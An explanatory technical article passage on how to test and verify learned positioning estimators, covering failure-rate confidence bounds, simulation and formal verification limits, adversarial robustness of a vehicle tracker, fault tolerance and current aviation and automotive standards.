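| A search that finds nothing | this search, with this much computing time, found no failure | failures that the search missed |
| Formal verification | no failure exists within a mathematical model of the system and its disturbances | anything outside the model |

A single reproducible failure refutes the claim that an estimator never fails in the tested setting. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence for that claim. Julian and colleagues found no way to steer the taxiing aircraft off course at a brightness limit of 0.027, but a better search might have found one.

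### Failure rates from random trials

If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large $n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A single failure raises the limit noticeably:

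| Runs | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% |

Majewski and Żugaj tested their learned drone filter on three recordings. Even if all three count as independent successes, the true failure rate on such flights could be as high as 63 per cent. Park and Yoo's spoofing monitor flagged all 20 attacked flights at each of several drift rates, but it could still miss up to 14 per cent of attacks at any one of those rates.

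*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) uses $e^{-\lambda t}$ as the probability of $t$ hours without a failure, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate per hour. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit on $\lambda$ of about $3/t$. Showing that a system meets a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour therefore takes about 30 million hours without a failure. That is about 3,400 years of nonstop operation for one vehicle, or 3.4 years for 1,000 vehicles.

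An estimator that only just met the target would have a 5 per cent chance of completing those hours without a failure, and one that failed a tenth as often would have a 74 per cent chance. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, raise the same problem with judging self-driving cars by miles driven. Such a test requires billions of miles, and the developer has to repeat it after every software update.

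The limits in the table also hold only if the developer tests a single version. If ten versions each have a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one completes 10,000 runs without a failure. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again on new runs. A version repaired after a failure also needs new runs, because the old runs have become development data.

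Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, an engineer states only a partial belief, such as a 90 per cent probability that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. The method finds the highest and lowest expected failure rates among all the probability distributions that fit this belief. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the highest is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, compared with a 95 per cent upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴ from the test alone. The two figures measure slightly different things, but most of the improvement clearly comes from the belief. Years of service could support such a belief for an established filter, but a newly trained network has no service record.

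### When 10,000 runs count as one

Runs from one simulator can be independent of each other and still share the simulator's errors. They may also not be independent. For example, 10,000 runs might consist of 100 noise sequences on each of 100 routes. If failures depend mainly on the route, these runs amount to about 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

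All the runs might also use the same IMU model. If that model leaves out a property of the real sensor that makes the estimator fail, all 10,000 runs count as one trial of the model. With $n=1$, the formula gives a limit of 95 per cent. Another million runs would tighten the limit for the simulator but provide no more evidence about the missing property.

The results also have to be combined with how often each scenario occurs. If scenario $i$ occurs $f_i$ times per hour and the estimator fails with probability $p_i$ each time, the overall failure rate is

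$$\lambda=\sum_i f_i\,p_i$$

If a 30 s outage occurs once in ten hours of driving, 10,000 outage runs without a failure put an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour on the rate of failures from such outages. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 3 million runs without a failure. At one minute each, those runs amount to 50,000 hours of simulated driving, which a computer running at 100 times real speed would finish in about three weeks. Encountering as many outages in ordinary driving would take 30 million hours.

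This saving is the strongest argument for simulation, but it depends on knowing the frequencies. In a city where outages occur every hour, the same test result gives a failure rate ten times as high. The list of scenarios must also be complete. If 1,000 recorded hours contain no frozen fix, frozen fixes could still occur up to 0.003 times per hour. An estimator that always fails on them could exceed a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour by a factor of 30,000. With ten scenarios, the tester should also use a more conservative upper limit for each, about $5.3/n$ instead of $3/n$, to keep 95 per cent confidence in the total.

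Simulation also lets testers crash a vehicle without hurting anyone, know its true position at all times, and give two estimators exactly the same disturbance. It is very good at exposing weak designs, because an estimator that fails with ideal noise and a perfectly known motion model is unlikely to do better on a real road. Antonante and colleagues say that simulation makes large-scale testing more practical, but they describe building a realistic simulator as an open problem, in some respects harder than self-driving itself. A simulator's errors matter less when engineers use it to reject an estimator than when they use it to certify one.

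### Proving a limit on the error

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case in a defined set, including cases that no test has tried. The example filter is simple enough to verify by hand. Assume that the IMU's distance error $w$ never exceeds 0.5 m per second, that no GNSS fix has an error $v$ above 5 m, and that there is no gate. The position error after each update is

$$e_t=(1-K)(e_{t-1}+w_t)+K v_t$$

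If the previous error was at most 5.75 m, the new one is at most 0.6 × 6.25 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.75 m. A filter that starts within 5.75 m of the true position therefore stays within that distance as long as the assumptions hold, whatever the order of the errors, a guarantee that no number of random runs could establish.

The same argument works for a learned gain if the program keeps the gain within fixed bounds, and it requires no analysis of the network. With a gain anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7 at each step, the error stays below 9.5 m. If the gain can fall to zero, the estimate could go uncorrected by GNSS indefinitely, and the error would have no limit.

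A proof applies only when its assumptions hold, though. A reflected signal that shifts a fix by 7 m immediately violates the assumptions of the first proof. An accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s² also violates them once the velocity has gone uncorrected for more than ten seconds, because the IMU's distance error then grows by more than 0.5 m per second.

### Huang and colleagues' vehicle tracker

When a filter processes a network's output, a proof about the network is not enough to support a claim about the whole system. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, found that a tracking system could absorb some of its networks' errors but also had an extra level of uncertainty that analysing the networks alone could not determine.

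*Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) verifies a system's neural networks and Kalman filter together. The system tracks one ground vehicle in video from an aircraft. The networks detect the vehicles in each frame, and the filter corrects its estimate with the detection nearest to its prediction. The adversary alters the image so that the networks miss one or more vehicles. The filter then uses the nearest remaining detection, which may be a different vehicle, or makes no correction if none is close enough.

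The number of possible detections in a frame is finite, so the possible tracks form a tree. At each step, every detection the filter could be made to use starts a new branch, and each branch has a cost, the size of the image changes needed to hide all the nearer vehicles. Huang and colleagues define two properties on this tree. If $s_k$ is the original estimate at step $k$ and $\tilde s_k$ the estimate under attack, robustness depends on the cheapest attack that causes a large total deviation:

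$$\min\ \text{cost}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k\|s_k-\tilde s_k\|>\epsilon_1$$

Resilience concerns recovery. It depends on the smallest peak deviation among the tracks that are still wrong at the end:

$$\min\ \max_k\|s_k-\tilde s_k\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|s_{\text{end}}-\tilde s_{\text{end}}\|>\epsilon_2$$

The program lists every track and finds both minimum values. In one scene with an attack on three consecutive steps, there were 17 tracks, including the original. Huang and colleagues set $\epsilon_1$ to 120 and $\epsilon_2$ to 1. Four of the attacked tracks illustrate the results:

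| Attack cost | Total deviation | Largest deviation | Final deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 |
| 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 |
| 19.44 | 103.17 | 26.62 | 0.07 |
| 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 |

The smallest image change that broke the robustness limit had a size of 6.81. A change of 19.44 did much less harm, so a tester who tried only the largest changes could have missed the worst weakness. A change of 20.01 broke the limit, but the tracker recovered completely. Every attacked track with a peak deviation of 30.51 or less recovered, and the smallest peak deviation without recovery was 53.65.

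The guarantee reported by Huang and colleagues depends on DeepFool, an attack program that looks for the smallest harmful change to an image and may not find it. They write that no attacker can succeed with changes smaller than the verified threshold, but if a better program halved the size of every change, that threshold would fall from 6.81 to 3.4. The search covered every choice of detection in the model but not every possible image, so the result is only partly a proof. It also holds only for that scene and attack period, and it excludes attacks that move a detection instead of hiding it.

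Larger problems may take too long to verify. Huang and colleagues prove that verification is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Their search avoids repeated calculations, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of branches, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of attacked steps.

Huang and colleagues then added a monitor that raises an alarm when the filter's uncertainty grows, and extra Kalman filters that track neighbouring vehicles so that the main filter doesn't switch to one of them. With both changes, no attack succeeded in the same scene. They report the robustness limit as infinite, which can only mean that no attack of the modelled kind remained. The extra filters worked less well in bends because they assumed a constant velocity. Neither change helped the tracker return to the right vehicle after it switched to a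 wrong one.

### Estimators with memory

Huang and colleagues left recurrent networks and failed components to future work, though they expect their definitions to apply to both. KalmanNet would be harder to verify than their tracker because its position fixes can take any value, so the possible tracks don't form a finite tree. Each fix also changes the network's memory and its later gains.

One approach is to unroll the network over a fixed number of steps and calculate the range of possible values at each. Simple range calculations quickly become too loose. With perfect measurements, the example filter's error changes from $e$ to $e-0.4e$ at each step. If $e$ lies between −1 and 1 m, the new range is actually ±0.6 m, but a program that treats the two occurrences of $e$ as unrelated calculates ±1.4 m. After ten steps, the true range is ±6 mm and the calculated one is ±29 m. A useful verification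 program therefore has to track how the values depend on one another.

The hand proof above instead uses a range that the error cannot leave in a single step, so it covers runs of any length. For a recurrent network, the range must also include the memory, and finding a suitable range is the hard part. Rober and colleagues avoided this problem when deriving guaranteed limits for a localisation network, because that network uses only the latest three sets of measurements.

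### What fault tolerance adds to low error

In *Technical Report: Time-Bounded Resilience*, Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024) show in a more general setting that the number of faults in a fault hypothesis matters. They call a system resilient if it can reach its goal in time despite a limited number of disruptions. Their example is a researcher who has to reach a conference despite travel problems.

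To handle one disruption, a system needs an initial plan that, whatever the disruption, it can replace with a new plan that still reaches the goal in time. Each further disruption adds another round in which the system must have a response to whatever happens, and this makes the problem harder in the worst case. A system that passes every test with one fault may therefore still fail with two.

The system also has to detect the fault in time, and average error does not show how soon that is. Suppose a receiver keeps repeating its last fix while the example vehicle moves at 10 m/s. The filter's position error is 10.4 m after it accepts two of these frozen fixes and 18.2 m after three. If the program then switches to dead reckoning until 30 s after the last good fix, with an accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s² acting in the same direction, the final error is about 33 m with two accepted frozen fixes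 and just over 40 m with three. To stay within an alert limit of 40 m, the program has to detect the fault before the filter accepts a third frozen fix.

Detecting a failure isn't always enough to determine which component to switch off, a task Antonante and colleagues call fault identification. If two position sources differ by 20 m, at least one is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which. With a third source, the program can identify the faulty one if no more than one is faulty. Antonante and colleagues derive limits of this kind on the number of faults a system can identify. They also tested their monitors on self-driving software in a simulator. In realistic scenarios, the monitors detected failures early enough to stop the vehicle before an accident.

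After identifying a fault, the system needs a fallback that can deliver the promised service without the failed component. It also needs a rule for returning to normal once the component works again. A fault-tolerance test should therefore record the detection time, which component the system identified as faulty, the error during the fallback and the recovery time.

### Shared training data

A second estimator is often the fallback, but it helps only if it keeps working when the first one fails. Two networks with different designs can fail together if they learned from the same data. If the training recordings contain no outage longer than 10 s, both may fail during a 30 s outage. If the reference positions in those recordings are all 1 m too far east, both networks may learn the same error, and comparing their outputs will not reveal it. A classical filter avoids the shared training data,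 but it is not independent of the networks if it uses the same IMU.

Independence is also hard to confirm by testing. Suppose two estimators each fail in 10 of 10,000 runs, but never in the same run. If their failures were independent, both would fail together in about one run in a million. The test can only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the joint failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times higher. A single joint failure would be strong evidence against independence, because independent failures would have only a 1 per cent chance of coinciding in 10,000 runs.

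A more efficient test runs the second estimator only on cases in which the first has failed. If the second works in 3,000 such cases, collected at random, its failure rate in those cases is below 0.1 per cent. The first estimator fails in 0.1 per cent of runs, so the two together meet the required rate of one in a million. Collecting the 3,000 failures would take about 3 million runs of the first estimator, which is feasible in simulation but hardly feasible on the road.

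### From an overbroad claim to a supported one

A developer might write that "the estimator is robust to GNSS failures" after three kinds of test. In 10,000 independent simulated drives with a flagged 30 s outage, the position error never exceeded 40 m. It also stayed below 40 m in 30 recorded drives with the fixes deleted for 30 s. Finally, a gradient search that could shift each fix by up to 2 m found no error above 10 m. These results would support the following statement:

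> In simulated drives with one flagged GNSS outage of 30 s and an accelerometer bias of at most 0.05 m/s², the position error exceeds 40 m in fewer than 3 of 10,000 drives, with 95 per cent confidence. The error never exceeded 40 m in 30 recorded drives with deleted fixes, which gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the rate of such errors in similar drives. A gradient search that could shift each fix by up to 2 m found no error above 10 m from 50 random starts.

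The new version replaces "GNSS failures" with the two disturbances the developer tested, and "robust" with error limits. It keeps the simulated and recorded results separate because the simulated runs can lower the 10 per cent limit only if separate evidence shows that the simulator matches real drives. The sentence about the search gives what was found without presenting it as the maximum.

The developer would have to test faults that the sensor doesn't flag, such as a position fix that stops updating, and show that the system detects them and recovers, before calling the estimator fault-tolerant. A claim about failures per hour would also require knowing how often outages occur where the vehicle will operate.

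### Standards and guidance in late 2026

Aviation guidance calls for much of this evidence, but important parts of it are still in draft. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing as part of AI assurance, along with checks on the training data and performance monitoring. It suggests that authorities ask whether the validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how it connects to the safety assessment. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much the operation relies on the system. The paper does not specify a required number of trials or a list of sensor faults, so an applicant would still have to justify its choice of both.

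EASA's framework also requires an operational design domain for the learned component, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). This domain describes the conditions in which the component must work as expected, and it guides the selection of training data. A state estimator also needs a fault hypothesis, which lists the faults it must tolerate. A domain that includes "city streets" doesn't specify whether the estimator must keep working there when its position fix stops updating.

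EASA published its first proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. It describes them as a response to the European Union's AI Act that should also prepare for AI in other areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper, which extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation with little or no human involvement. The consultation on the draft ran until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

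The main industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing ARP6983 / ED-324, which covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. Their August 2025 document, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and several supporting reports are due in June 2027. A developer can't yet claim compliance with a published version.

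ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft international standard, extends robustness assessment to the whole life of an AI system. It defines stability as the ability to produce an unchanged output under specified changes to the input. This definition suits a classifier better than a state estimator. With a gain of zero, the example filter would ignore every GNSS fix, so it would be perfectly stable against changes to the fixes, but its position estimate would drift without limit. A limit on the error is a more useful requirement for an estimator.

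Antonante and colleagues explain that ISO 26262, a car industry standard, deals mostly with electronic systems and less with algorithms. ISO 21448 adds the risks from unexpected operating conditions. UL 4600, written for highly automated vehicles, requires a complete safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) but lets the developer choose the methods. ISO added PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024.

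Guidance on resilient positioning comes closer to defining fault tolerance. The US Department of Homeland Security's framework for resilient positioning equipment has four levels, and the IEEE started a project, P1952, to write a standard. Level 1 requires the equipment to recover after the threat ends. Level 2 also requires it to keep providing a position during the threat, though the error may grow without limit. Level 3 requires a bounded loss of accuracy, and Level 4 allows no loss. An estimator that has only a cheap IMU during an outage can't get past Level 2, however well it was trained, because its error keeps growing until position fixes return.
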